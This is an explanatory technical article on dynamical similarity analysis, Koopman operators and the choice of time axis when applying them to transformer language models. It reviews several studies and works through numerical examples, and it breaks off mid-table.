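# Comparing transformers and large language models by their dynamics

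## What a dynamics-based comparison measures and what a transformer is

Dynamics-based comparison tests whether two neural networks compute in the same way. It compares the rules that take each network from one pattern of activity to the next, rather than the shapes of those patterns. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers developed such methods for recurrent networks, which apply the same rule at every time step. A prominent example is dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Geometry*. Most large language models are instead transformers, an architecture in which nothing corresponds as clearly to time.

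### States, rules and trajectories

A recurrent neural network (RNN) keeps a list of numbers, its state, and updates the list at every time step. The smallest useful example has a state of one number, h, and this rule:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u(t))

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The state is the set of numbers that, together with any input, determines what the system does at the next step. The input, u(t), is anything outside the state that changes the next state. If the input is always zero, the network is autonomous, meaning it follows the same rule at every step and receives nothing from outside. It then has two stable resting points, at about 0.957 and −0.957.

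Suppose the network rests at −0.957 and a single pulse of u = 3 arrives. The state jumps to 0.795, climbs through 0.920 and 0.951 towards 0.957, and stays there after the pulse ends. This sequence of states is a trajectory. The network has stored one bit, the sign of the last pulse.

A second network follows the rule h(t+1) = tanh(u(t)), so its state has no effect on its own future. At every step, an experimenter gives it 2h(t) + u(t) as input, computed from a recording of the first network. If both networks start from the same state, their trajectories are identical. If the experimenter sets both inputs to zero, the first network stays at 0.957, while the second drops to 0 in one step. Two networks can therefore produce identical activations under different rules, and the difference appears only when something disturbs the state or the input changes.

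Two networks can also follow the same rule while their clouds differ in shape. This happens when one network's state is a rotated or stretched copy of the other's, so that the rules differ only in their coordinates. Mathematicians call such systems topologically conjugate. Let f and g be the rules of two systems, and let φ pair every state of the first with exactly one state of the second, continuously in both directions. The systems are conjugate if φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x)) for every state x. This means that taking a step and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and then taking the step. Conjugacy is the usual formal meaning of "the same computation", and DSA is meant to test for it.

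Older similarity measures do not compare dynamics. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) tabulates the similarity between every pair of recorded activations within each network, then compares the two networks' tables. Procrustes analysis rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs*, point out that both methods treat a trajectory as a static trace. Shuffling the time steps of both recordings in the same way changes neither score.

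### Dynamical similarity analysis, step by step

To use DSA, the experimenter first runs each network many times, from different starting states or with different inputs, and records its activations at equal intervals.

The rule behind the recordings is usually nonlinear, and nonlinear rules are hard to compare directly. The Koopman operator offers a way round. Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman operator theory*, define it through observables, which are functions that assign a number to each state. If F is the rule and g an observable, the operator K turns g into the function that gives g's value one step later:

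(Kg)(x) = g(F(x))

K is linear even when F is not, because adding two observables and then advancing the sum by a step gives the same result as advancing each and then adding. For example, the rule that squares a positive number x is nonlinear in x, but it simply doubles the observable log x at each step. However, K acts on the space of all observables, which has infinitely many dimensions, so in practice one has to pick a finite collection and hope that it nearly suffices.

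DSA uses delay embedding, which stacks the current observation x(t) and earlier ones, x(t−τ), x(t−2τ) and so on up to x(t−pτ), into one vector. The earlier observations can supply information that the current one lacks. For example, one photograph of a pendulum shows its position, but a second taken shortly afterwards makes it possible to work out its speed as well. The mathematician Floris Takens proved that enough delays can reconstruct a system from partial observations, which is useful because experimenters seldom record the whole state.

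DSA next reduces the stacked vectors to their r strongest directions and rescales these to equal variance, a step called whitening. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) then uses least squares to find the r-by-r matrix A that minimizes the sum of ‖v(t+1) − Av(t)‖² over time, where v(t) is the whitened vector at step t. A's accuracy in predicting the next step of the recorded data guides the choice of r and the number of delays. The eigenvalues of A, called its spectrum, describe the motion. An eigenvalue's magnitude gives the growth or decay per step, and its angle in the complex plane gives the rotation per step.

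Each network has now become a matrix, A₁ or A₂. DSA measures the distance between them as

d(A₁, A₂) = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ Cᵀ‖, over all orthogonal matrices C

An orthogonal matrix C is a rotation, a reflection or a combination of the two, and its transpose Cᵀ undoes it. The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. C and Cᵀ appear on opposite sides of the dynamics matrix because that matrix gives each point in the state space an arrow to where the state goes next, and a change of coordinates must transform both the arrows and their starting points. Transforming only the arrows could make a stable system unstable.

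The software searches for the best C by gradient descent because no formula gives it. Ostrow and colleagues found that about 200 iterations were enough. They also use an angular version of the distance, which runs from 0 to π. Later, *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) sped the method up, and *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) separated a network's own dynamics from the effect of its inputs.

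### A worked example in two dimensions

Let A₁ rotate the plane by 30 degrees anticlockwise and shrink it by a tenth. Its rows are (0.779, −0.450) and (0.450, 0.779), and every trajectory spirals into the origin. Its mirror image, A₂, turns clockwise at the same rate. A reflection carries one spiral onto the other, so the DSA distance between them is 0. But rotations of the plane commute, so conjugating A₂ by a rotation C leaves it unchanged, and a search over rotations alone would give a distance of 1.27.

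We can also compare A₁ with A₃, which is 0.9 times the identity matrix and moves every state straight towards the origin. No choice of C alters A₃, since C times the identity times Cᵀ is the identity, so the distance is the Frobenius norm of A₁ − A₃. The diagonal entries of this difference are both −0.121 and the off-diagonal entries are ±0.450, and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.66. The angular version of the distance is 30 degrees, which is the angle A₁ rotates the state at each step.

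Comparing the eigenvalues gives the same distance. Both eigenvalues of A₁ have size 0.9, at angles of plus and minus 30 degrees, and each lies 0.466 from the eigenvalue 0.9 of A₃. The square root of the sum of these two squared distances is again 0.66. Ostrow and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for all normal matrices, those that commute with their own transpose.

If A₁ and A₃ both start from points spread evenly around a circle, then after every step both sets of points form the same, smaller circle. Procrustes analysis, a static comparison, finds a perfect match at any single step. If it has to fit all the steps at once with one rotation, it finds a mismatch, because the rotation needed to align the two systems grows by 30 degrees per step. Static measures can therefore detect some differences in movement, but there is no guarantee about which ones.

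The example also shows a weakness of DSA. Suppose a second experimenter records only the horizontal coordinate of the system A₁ and stacks two successive values. Those values obey x(t+1) = 1.559x(t) − 0.81x(t−1), which gives a matrix M with rows (1.559, −0.81) and (1, 0). M has the same eigenvalues as A₁ and describes the same system, yet the distance between M and A₁ is 1.28, nearly twice the distance between A₁ and the system that really differs. The distance is large because the delayed coordinates are a stretched version of the original ones, and a rotation cannot undo the stretching. Whitening does undo it here, provided that the original points spread evenly in all directions, so this seemingly minor rescaling step deserves attention.

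One can also compare the eigenvalues alone. *DSA*, the software that accompanies the paper, offers this option for users who care only about conjugacy. Ostrow, Eisen and Kozachkov note there that the orthogonal comparison also reflects transients, the temporary movements that precede the long-run behaviour. Under A₁ every state shrinks by a tenth at each step, whereas M carries the state (1, −1) to (2.369, 1), nearly doubling its length, before the decay sets in. Whether this counts as a real difference depends on whether the coordinates are meaningful.

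### How well it works on recurrent networks

The main evidence for DSA comes from systems whose dynamics researchers already understood. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 small recurrent networks, of four architectures, to remember the last pulse on each of three channels, a three-bit version of the network above. Earlier work had shown that such networks all learn the same solution, with eight stable resting points arranged like the corners of a cube. The networks clustered by architecture under Procrustes analysis but not under DSA, which gave distances near zero. A classifier trained to identify the architectures from the DSA distances did little better than chance.

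For the converse case, they simulated three noisy systems that accumulate evidence for a decision. One has two stable states, one can rest anywhere along a line, and one always falls back to a single point. They tuned the inputs to the last two until the average trajectories of all three coincided, much as the second one-unit network above received its trajectory from outside. Procrustes analysis on the averages could not separate the systems, but DSA separated them almost perfectly. The noise made this possible because random nudges show whether and how a system returns to its course. Without noise, the recordings would have been identical, and no method that works from recordings alone could have told the systems apart.

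Guilhot and colleagues tested similarity measures on simulated chaotic systems, comparing two recordings that shared an underlying signal and differed only in their noise. DSA changed least as the noise fell, by 0.017, compared with 0.045 for CKA and 0.039 for Procrustes, an advantage they call very slight. It also stayed furthest from zero, the value a full match should give. A DSA distance of 0.4 therefore does not mean half as much difference as 0.8, and even a small distance is hard to interpret without knowing the distance between two copies of the same system.

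In *Beyond DSA*, Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) raise a more basic objection by showing that an orthogonal match between Koopman operators is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. It is not necessary because most relabellings φ stretch some regions of the state space and squeeze others, so the matrix that translates observables from one system to the other is not orthogonal. The stretched coordinates of M were a linear case, which whitening could repair. For a nonlinear case, they took a rule that pulls every number between 0 and 1 towards ½ and rewrote it in increasingly wavy coordinates. The dynamics stayed the same by construction, but DSA's distance, scaled for the size of the matrices, rose from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8.

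Two systems can have matching Koopman operators and still not be the same up to relabelling, as an old result on shifts shows. The first system consists of all two-sided infinite sequences of two symbols, with the rule "move everything one place to the left". The second applies the same rule to sequences of three symbols. Their Koopman operators match under a unitary transformation, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation. But 2ⁿ sequences return to themselves after n steps in the first system and 3ⁿ in the second, so no relabelling can turn one system into the other.

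Godara and colleagues propose a remedy, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, which allows only alignments that a relabelling of states could produce. In the test with wavy coordinates, its distance never exceeded about 0.08. However, the test used one-dimensional systems and supplied the method with a family of relabellings that included the true one. Nobody has such a family for two trained language models. For now, DSA remains the more practical tool, and a low DSA distance is best read as evidence that two fitted linear models agree up to rotation. How well this agreement reflects the networks depends on how well the models fit and on whether both networks had the same recording procedure, delays and whitening.

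### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. They are called decoder-only because the original transformer, built for translation, also had a separate encoder for the source text.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, follow the computation from start to finish. The model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for every entry in the vocabulary. That row is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for the token and to which every layer adds its output. Models also supply information about the token's position, some of them by adding it to this first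 vector. The stream has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In the shortest notation, with h(l) for the stream after l layers:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

This looks much like the update of a recurrent network, with two complications. First, each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step, which is why f has a subscript. Second, h(l) has to stand for the streams of all the tokens together, because a layer mixes them.

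The mixing happens in attention, the first half of the layer. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel. For the token at position i, a head computes a query vector from that token's stream, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream of every token up to and including i. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more weight the corresponding value receives. The softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. The head then applies a linear map to the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the stream at position i. In the second half of the layer, a feedforward network applies a nonlinear function to the stream at position i alone and adds the result back.

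If the state is a single token's residual stream, the information attention brings in from other positions counts as input. Only the feedforward half of each layer depends on that stream alone.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) observes that the residual stream has no privileged basis. If you rotate the stream and adjust every weight matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves as before. The choice of rotation is therefore arbitrary, which suits DSA because its distance ignores rotations. The observation sets aside layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each half of a layer and, in its older form, also subtracts the mean of its entries. Subtracting the mean singles out one direction in the space. Some newer models, including Llama 2, omit the subtraction.

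Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the residual streams of earlier tokens don't change when later ones arrive. Software therefore computes each token's keys and values once and stores them in the key-value cache. When a new token arrives, only that token has to run through the layers, using the cached keys and values. The cache grows with the text, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size however long it runs. In a plain design with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, each token adds one key and one value of that length in every layer, or 262,144 numbers in total.

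To write text, the model multiplies the last token's final stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each entry in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds it back in as the next input. The draw is the only random step, and it passes on only the chosen token, not the rest of the information in the final stream.

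In the one-unit network, a single index t counted both applications of the rule and arrivals of inputs. A transformer has different indices for these. The layer number counts updates to a residual stream, with a different rule at each layer. The position in the text counts input tokens, and during generation the model's output at each step becomes its next input. Ostrow and colleagues remark that DSA could apply to generative transformers, but their experiments include none. Anyone recording a trajectory from a language model must first choose which index to treat as time.

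## Choosing what counts as time

DSA software will return a fitted operator whether time means a transformer's layers, the positions in a text or the steps of generation, because a least-squares fit always has an answer. Whether that matrix describes the network depends on four conditions:

- The network follows the same rule at every step.
- The recorded state is complete, so that together with any input it determines the next state.
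- Inputs are either absent or recorded.
- The trajectories have enough steps to pass through similar states repeatedly.

### What goes wrong when a condition fails

DSA fits one matrix to all the steps of a recording, and the Koopman operator that the matrix approximates is also defined for a single unchanging rule. If the rule varies between steps, the least-squares fit blends the variants and may resemble none of them. For example, a system that doubles a number on odd steps and halves it on even ones can produce 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. The multiplier that best predicts the next value is 0.8, which wrongly implies a steady decay towards zero. Adding a single delay fixes this example, because each value equals the one two steps earlier. But delays help only when recent values indicate which rule comes next.

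An incomplete state has a similar effect. Suppose an experimenter records only the horizontal coordinate of the spiral A₁ from the previous section and uses no delays. If the starting points spread evenly around a circle, the best multiplier is 0.779, which gives a decay of 22 per cent per step and no rotation. The real system shrinks by 10 per cent and turns by 30 degrees per step. The fit misses this because the next horizontal position also depends on the vertical one, which was not recorded. Stacking two successive values recovers the true eigenvalues, as the matrix M showed. For nonlinear systems the right number of delays is harder to find, and *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) lists this tuning among DSA's practical difficulties.

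Unrecorded inputs can be mistaken for the network's own dynamics. If a network without memory copies its input, and that input shrinks by a tenth at every step, the activations shrink by a tenth too. A fit that ignores the input then gives an eigenvalue of 0.9, which comes entirely from the input. *BRAID* (2025), a method for modelling brain recordings, accounts for measured inputs for this reason.

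Recording the input may not be enough if some of the system's variables are unrecorded. Huang and colleagues simulated four systems by combining two internal rules with two ways of responding to input. Each system had 20 variables, of which they recorded two. They then used a silhouette score, where 1 is perfect separation, to measure how well various distances grouped the runs by internal rule. In a sample run, ordinary DMD scored 0.6 and a version that included the inputs scored only 0.68, because an input also acts on the unrecorded variables, which affect the recorded ones some steps later. Their own method, designed for this situation, scored 0.94. When they grouped the runs by response to input instead, the version of DMD with inputs scored 0.19 and their method scored 0.83.

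A recording needs enough steps partly because an r-by-r matrix can exactly reproduce r independent pairs of successive states, whatever process generated them. A perfect fit to a short recording is therefore no evidence that the matrix has captured the underlying dynamics. Delays increase the number of steps needed because each stacked vector covers a stretch of the trajectory. Ostrow and colleagues used 75 delays for their memory networks and 100 for their decision systems. Guilhot and colleagues used 33 delays, six steps apart, which gives a window of almost 200 steps.

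Similar states also have to recur. If a system follows a rule, the same state always has the same successor, and an experimenter can test this only if the recording contains similar states more than once. These repeats can come from one long trajectory or from many short ones that cross the same region.

### Layers, token positions and generation steps

With h_i(l) for the residual stream of token i after l layers, the layer update from the previous section becomes:

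h_i(l+1) = h_i(l) + f_l(h_1(l), …, h_i(l))

If the layers are the time axis, the main problem is that f changes from one layer to the next, because the weights differ. *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats depth as non-autonomous and fits a separate matrix to each layer. It pairs the streams before and after a layer over many inputs, so the data points are independent samples rather than successive moments of one trajectory.

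This accounts for the change of rule, but the eigenvalues lose their usual meaning. An eigenvalue of 0.9 implies a decay to about 0.35 of the original size after ten steps only if the same matrix is applied each time. When the matrices differ, their eigenvalues don't determine their combined effect. For example, suppose one layer sends (x, y) to (0, 2x) and the next sends (x, y) to (2y, 0). All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, which would normally mean that every state shrinks to zero, but applying the two layers in succession turns (1, 0) into (4, 0).

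Depth also provides few time steps. A model with 32 layers gives 32 steps, or 64 if the attention and feedforward halves of each layer count separately. The delay window that Guilhot and colleagues used is too long for either. Running more texts through the model adds trajectories, but each one still ends at the last layer. Looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly, are the main exception to both problems.

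The other two conditions depend on the choice of state. If the state is a single token's stream, the experimenter can record the input from attention, because every number in an open model is accessible. If the state is the streams of all the tokens together, nothing enters from outside after the first layer. However, in a model with 4,096 numbers per stream, the state for a 1,000-token text then contains about four million numbers.

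Along token positions the rule is constant, since every token passes through the same weights. With c(i) for the key-value cache after i tokens and w(i+1) for the next token, the update is:

c(i+1) = G(c(i), w(i+1))

Here G needs no subscript. The inputs are also known, because the experimenter chose the text. However, the fitting method has to accept inputs, which ordinary DSA does not.

The difficulty is choosing the state. When a model processes a given text, the stream that leaves the last layer at one token has no effect on the streams at later tokens. Attention takes its keys and values from the streams that enter a layer, so the final output serves only to predict the next token. It is convenient to record one stream per token, usually at the last layer, and treat the sequence as a trajectory, but these final streams resemble the one-unit network with the rule h(t+1) = tanh(u(t)),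 whose state had no effect on its own future. Successive streams may look alike because they depend on much the same text, not because one produces the next. Streams from lower layers do influence later tokens, through the keys and values of the layers above them, but no single one contains the whole cache.

If the experimenter instead takes the cache as the state, the state is complete, but it grows at every step. In the plain 32-layer design, the cache holds about 262 million numbers after 1,000 tokens. The state can never recur, because a cache of 1,000 tokens can't equal a cache of 999. Along this axis, each available state is either complete or able to recur, but not both. Delays offer a compromise, since the streams of the last few tokens carry some of the information in the cache.

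During generation, a complete state consists of the cache and the latest token's final stream, which the software uses to pick the next token. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding), the process is autonomous. If it draws a token at random, the draw is an input, and saving the chosen token records it.

Mezić and colleagues also describe a Koopman operator for random systems, which gives the expected value of an observable at the next step:

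(Kg)(x) = E[g(next state), given the current state x]

Using an expected value removes the need to know the draws, but it can describe a text poorly. If a model is equally likely to continue with "yes" or "no", the average of the two resulting states may be a state the model never enters.

The text so far is also a complete state, because the weights are fixed and the text determines every stream and every entry in the cache. This state is much smaller, but it still grows by one token per step. If the software keeps only a fixed number of recent tokens and recomputes everything from them, the state stops growing and could in principle repeat.

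| Time axis | Same rule at every step | Complete state | Inputs absent or recorded | Enough steps and recurring states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | Fails: each layer has its own weights | Met by one token's stream, if attention from other positions counts as input | Met if the experimenter records that input or includes all the streams in the state | Fails: a 32-layer model takes 32 steps |
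| Token positions | Met: every token meets the same weights | Fails for a single stream; met by the cache | Met if the method accepts the known tokens as inputs | Many steps, but the full cache never recurs |
| Generation steps | Met: the same weights and decoding procedure apply throughout | Fails for a single stream; met by the cache with the latest final stream, or by the text | Met under greedy decoding; random draws need recording | Many steps, but the full state never recurs unless the software discards old tokens |

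These failures are matters of degree, and recurrent networks do not satisfy every condition perfectly either. The memory networks that Ostrow and colleagues compared received input pulses that DSA did not model. But all 240 networks received the same 64 input sequences, so differences in input could not create differences between networks. Giving two language models the same text offers similar protection, but it can also make the models look alike merely because they are responding to the same input.

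### Adding the step number to the state

Mathematicians have a standard way to make any process autonomous. If the rule at step n is F_n, add n to the state and define a new rule:

G(x, n) = (F_n(x), n+1)

G is the same at every step because the state now includes the layer number, which determines which F to apply. The transformer therefore meets the requirement of a constant rule. But the layer number always increases, so no state recurs, and the new system has no resting points or cycles to compare.

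Conjugacy then becomes far too easy to satisfy. Compare the rule that doubles a number with the rule that halves it. The two are not conjugate, since one drives every number except zero away from zero and the other pulls every number towards it. With the step number added, they become (x, n) → (2x, n+1) and (x, n) → (x/2, n+1). Now relabel each state of the doubling system by

φ(x, n) = (x/4ⁿ, n)

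Doubling x and then relabelling gives x/(2·4ⁿ) at step n+1, and so does relabelling first and then halving. By the formal definition, a system that grows and a system that shrinks therefore perform the same computation.

The example generalises to any system in which every step is continuous and has a continuous inverse. We can label each state by its starting point and step number, and in these labels all such systems follow the same rule, which is to keep the starting point and add one to the step. Any two networks with reversible layers and streams of equal size would therefore be conjugate, trained or not. Real transformer layers need not be reversible, but a definition that treats all such networks as equivalent cannot be a useful test of how networks compute.

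The fitted operator has the same problem. To let DMD use the layer number fully, an experimenter can give each layer its own block of coordinates, which contains the stream while that layer is active and zeros otherwise. The fitted matrix then moves the contents of each block to the next one and, after the last layer, out of the system. A matrix of this form has only zero eigenvalues regardless of what the layers do, so comparing spectra would not distinguish between transformers of the same depth and width. The orthogonal comparison would do slightly better because it could detect how much the layers stretch the stream, but it could not detect how they rotate it, since the matrix C can rotate each block separately.

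One can restore some content by restricting the relabelling, in the spirit of the remedy that Godara and colleagues propose. Suppose we require one relabelling ψ of the stream that works at every layer. Two networks with rules F_n and H_n then match if

ψ(F_n(x)) = H_n(ψ(x)) for every layer n and every stream x

This restriction alone stops doubling from matching halving, and the added step number contributes nothing. However, the comparison is now layer by layer, so it requires deciding which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of the other.

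### Training steps as a contrast

Training fits the four conditions more naturally. The state is the list of weights, w, and the optimiser supplies the rule. For gradient descent, with L for the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and η for the size of the steps:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

If η stays constant and every step uses all the training data, the update rule never changes, the weights are the complete state and there is no outside input. In practice, most runs use a random batch of examples at each step, which acts as an input. The Adam optimiser also keeps running averages of past gradients, which belong in the state. Still, a run can last for thousands of steps, and an experimenter can restart it from slightly altered weights to see how neighbouring states evolve.

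Ostrow and colleagues used training as the time axis in one of their tests of DSA. They tracked 21 summary statistics from convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images, during training under four different learning rules. The method had to recognise the learning rule, which governed every step of training. A simple classifier using the DSA distances identified the rule with 88.5 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for a classifier in earlier work on the same data.

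*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023) compares training runs, including those of transformers, by the eigenvalues of their fitted operators. Redman and colleagues rely on a theorem that two systems that each settle into a stable resting point are conjugate exactly when their Koopman eigenvalues agree. The theorem doesn't cover the shifts on two and three symbols, which have matching operators without being conjugate, because they are chaotic. Redman and colleagues assume that useful training avoids chaos.

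The theorem also needs a stricter notion of conjugacy than the one in the previous section, because the relabelling must be smooth in both directions. If it only has to be continuous in both directions, rules with different eigenvalues can still be conjugate. For example, the rules x/2 and x/3 have different eigenvalues, but raising the size of x to the power 1.585 and keeping its sign turns the first into the second. This relabelling is continuous in both directions, but its inverse is infinitely steep at zero and so isn't smooth there.

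Redman and colleagues measure the difference between two spectra with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far the eigenvalues of one would have to move to match those of the other. As a control, they pair each eigenvalue with the nearest one in the other spectrum, then swap the members of randomly chosen pairs and recompute the distance, repeating this shuffle 100 times. If very few shuffles give a distance as large as the original, the spectra are distinct.

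They first tried this on two optimisation methods, online mirror descent and online gradient descent, which earlier mathematical work had shown to be conjugate. In 25 per cent of shuffles, the distance was at least as large as the distance without shuffling, so the control did not distinguish the two methods. When each was compared with the bisection method, an unrelated procedure, the figure was 0 per cent.

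The transformer experiment was about grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but starts to answer new ones correctly only much later. The models had one layer and four attention heads, and they learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Earlier work had found that such models do not grok if the norm (overall size) of their weights is held at a small constant value during training. Redman and colleagues compared training with and without this constraint, using 20 random seeds and ten slightly perturbed starts for each seed.

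They analysed only the first 100 training steps, before the two groups' test losses had visibly separated. From each run they took the more than 65,000 weights leading to the output, reduced them to ten principal components, added 32 delays and kept ten Koopman modes. By my count of steps and delays, this leaves roughly 670 pairs of stacked vectors per seed. In a 32-layer transformer, 32 delays would have used every layer.

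The two groups differed in a pair of eigenvalues that describes an oscillation. In the constrained models this pair lay on the unit circle, which means the oscillation stays the same size. In the models that would later grok, the pair lay outside the circle, which means the oscillation grows. The difference remained when Redman and colleagues trained the constrained models for 200 steps, which brought their training loss closer to that of the other models. Their evidence for the transformers consists of eigenvalue plots, and they report neither a Wasserstein distance nor a shuffle result.

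They conclude that the training dynamics are not conjugate and suggest that grokking may be detectable before it happens. The evidence linking the difference to grokking is weaker than the evidence for the difference itself. The two groups followed different update rules because one held the norm constant, and stopping the weights from growing could by itself remove a growing oscillation. A better test would compare models that share an update rule and differ only in whether they grok. The growing oscillation is also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which assumes that both systems are settling down.

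One fitted matrix may not describe a whole training run, even when the update rule is constant. For two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-20, Redman and colleagues divided the first pass through the training data into windows of 100 steps. In both networks, the matrix fitted to the first window had the most distinctive eigenvalues, and the spectra became similar only after about 700 steps. The optimiser had not changed, but the weights had moved to a region where a different linear approximation fitted best.

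Training steps therefore come closest to meeting the conditions, because the rule is steady, there are plenty of steps, and training can be restarted from a nearby state. But they show how a network learns rather than how the finished network processes a text. Two models could follow the same learning dynamics on different data and end up computing different things.

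## Layers as time, with one linear rule for the whole network

Researchers treat depth as time even though each layer has its own weights, because training may lead the layers to do similar things. The strongest version of this idea is that a single matrix can represent all the layers.

### Small steps and smooth paths

The residual update has the same form as Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer. If dx/dt = f(x, t) gives the velocity of a moving point, Euler's method approximates the path by

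x(t+Δ) = x(t) + Δ·f(x(t), t)

With Δ = 1, this is the layer update h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)). The approximation is good if f changes little over one step. A transformer whose layers make small, gradually changing updates would therefore resemble a smooth flow sampled once per layer.

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for such a flow in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each residual stream. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded the last token's stream twice in each layer, before attention and before the feedforward network, which gives 64 points in depth. For each coordinate, they then measured the correlation across passages between its values at one point and its values at the next. The correlations started above 0.8 in the earliest layers and rose from there.

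They call this continuity unexpected because the stream has no privileged basis, so individual coordinates need not mean anything. But adding a small vector to a large one leaves most coordinates nearly unchanged in almost any basis. The correlations confirm that the steps are small, and they would be just as high if each layer followed a completely different rule from the others.

The steps also get longer. Fernando and Guitchounts define velocity as the length of the difference between successive streams, and it rises most steeply in the last third of the model. Successive streams still point in increasingly similar directions, which is possible because the stream itself grows. For example, a step of length 3 at right angles to a stream of length 10 gives a cosine similarity of 0.958 between the old and new streams. A step of length 6 at right angles to a stream of length 40 gives 0.989,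 although the velocity has doubled.

When they plotted each coordinate's value against its rate of change, the path circled 10.74 times on average, or about once every six points, compared with roughly zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They liken these loops to unstable periodic orbits. But any quantity that rises and falls traces loops in such a plot, because the path moves right while the rate of change is positive and left while the rate is negative. The loops show that the coordinates fluctuate in an orderly way, but not that the network returns to an earlier state.

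Their perturbation experiment is more informative. They found the two directions along which the recorded streams varied most and laid a grid over the plane that these directions span. They added each grid point to the average stream and inserted the resulting artificial stream into the model at a chosen layer, in place of the real one. When they did this at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path tended to return towards its original course. At layer 0 it often ended up far away, and at layer 31 the effect was even more drastic.

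Recovering from a displacement requires updates that depend on the stream's state and reduce the displacement. If each layer added the same vector whatever stream it received, the displacement would persist unchanged to the end, however small the steps. The failure to recover at layer 31 means little, though, because layers are numbered from 0 and this is the last one, with almost no computation left to correct the error.

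The cause of the recovery is less clear. If the experimenters replaced only the last token's stream, attention could have restored the lost information from the earlier tokens. The recovery would then have come from the input rather than from the stream's own dynamics. The test also used a single prompt and measured the return within a plane, leaving 4,094 other directions unmeasured. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that teleporting the state this way may not show how a model responds to subtler changes, and they suggest adding noise or swapping in activations from another text.

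### Near-linear from one layer to the next

A smooth path can still follow a complicated rule. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, asked how well a matrix can predict the streams after a layer from the streams before it. Let X and Y be tables of these streams, with one row per token, after subtracting the mean and scaling each table to a total size of 1. Their linearity score is

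1 − min ‖XA − Y‖², over all matrices A

A score of 1 means that some matrix predicts the layer's output perfectly. In models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, the scores were about 0.99.

A layer can get such a score without following any linear rule. Suppose it adds noise to the stream that is unrelated to anything in the stream and one tenth as large. The best matrix then copies the stream and misses only the noise, which makes up 0.01/1.01 of the squared size of the output, so the score is 0.99.

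Razzhigaev and colleagues saw this problem. They found that the layers' contributions are small compared with the stream, and that linearity fell significantly when they subtracted the earlier stream and scored only the change. When they trained small models with a penalty that pushed the streams of adjacent layers closer together, the layers became less linear by the score that excludes the residual part. The streams can therefore become more similar while the layers become less linear. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), which extends the method to models that handle images as well as text, also includes a score without the residual part.

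Averages can also hide the cases that matter. In one OPT model, some layers had a long tail of large errors, and Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that strongly nonlinear processing of a few tokens may greatly influence what the model does.

Each pair of adjacent layers had its own matrix A, so the result supports linear steps between layers but not a single linear rule for the whole network.

### One matrix for thirty-six layers

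Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, make the bolder claim and fit one matrix to every layer. They studied seven models: four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and three Llama models with 1 to 8 billion. The texts came from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Most of the detailed results concern Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers per stream. For each subject, the procedure is as follows:

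1. Run 100 questions through the model and record the stream at the start and after every layer. This gives 36 transitions per question, or 3,600 pairs of successive states. (Kayal and Dashti do not state which token's stream they use.)
2. Put all the pairs into one DMD fit, regardless of which layer they come from, and restrict the fitted operator to rank 100, so that it acts on 100 directions at most.
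3. Compute the operator's eigenvectors, called modes. Each is a direction that the operator only stretches or shrinks, or one of a pair that it rotates.
4. Rank the modes by energy, which measures how much each contributes to the recorded states at all layers, and keep the top 50.
5. Take the span of these 50 modes, which is the set of all vectors that combinations of them can produce. Kayal and Dashti call this subspace the subject's spectral fingerprint.

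To compare two subjects, they measure the angles between the subspaces. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest that any direction in one subspace makes with any direction in the other. The second is the smallest among directions at right angles to the first pair, and so on up to the fiftieth. The distance is

d = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θ₅₀²)

For instance, two planes in ordinary space that cross at 30 degrees share a line, so their angles are 0 and 30 degrees and their distance is 0.52 radians. Two fingerprints with no overlap, where every angle is 90 degrees, would be 11.1 radians apart.

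The operator's predictions missed the next layer's stream by 18.4 per cent of its length on average. Kayal and Dashti convert each error to variance explained, by which they mean 1 minus the squared relative error. The average over layers was 0.91, but the fit varied greatly with depth:

| Transition in Qwen2.5-3B | Variance explained |
|---|---|
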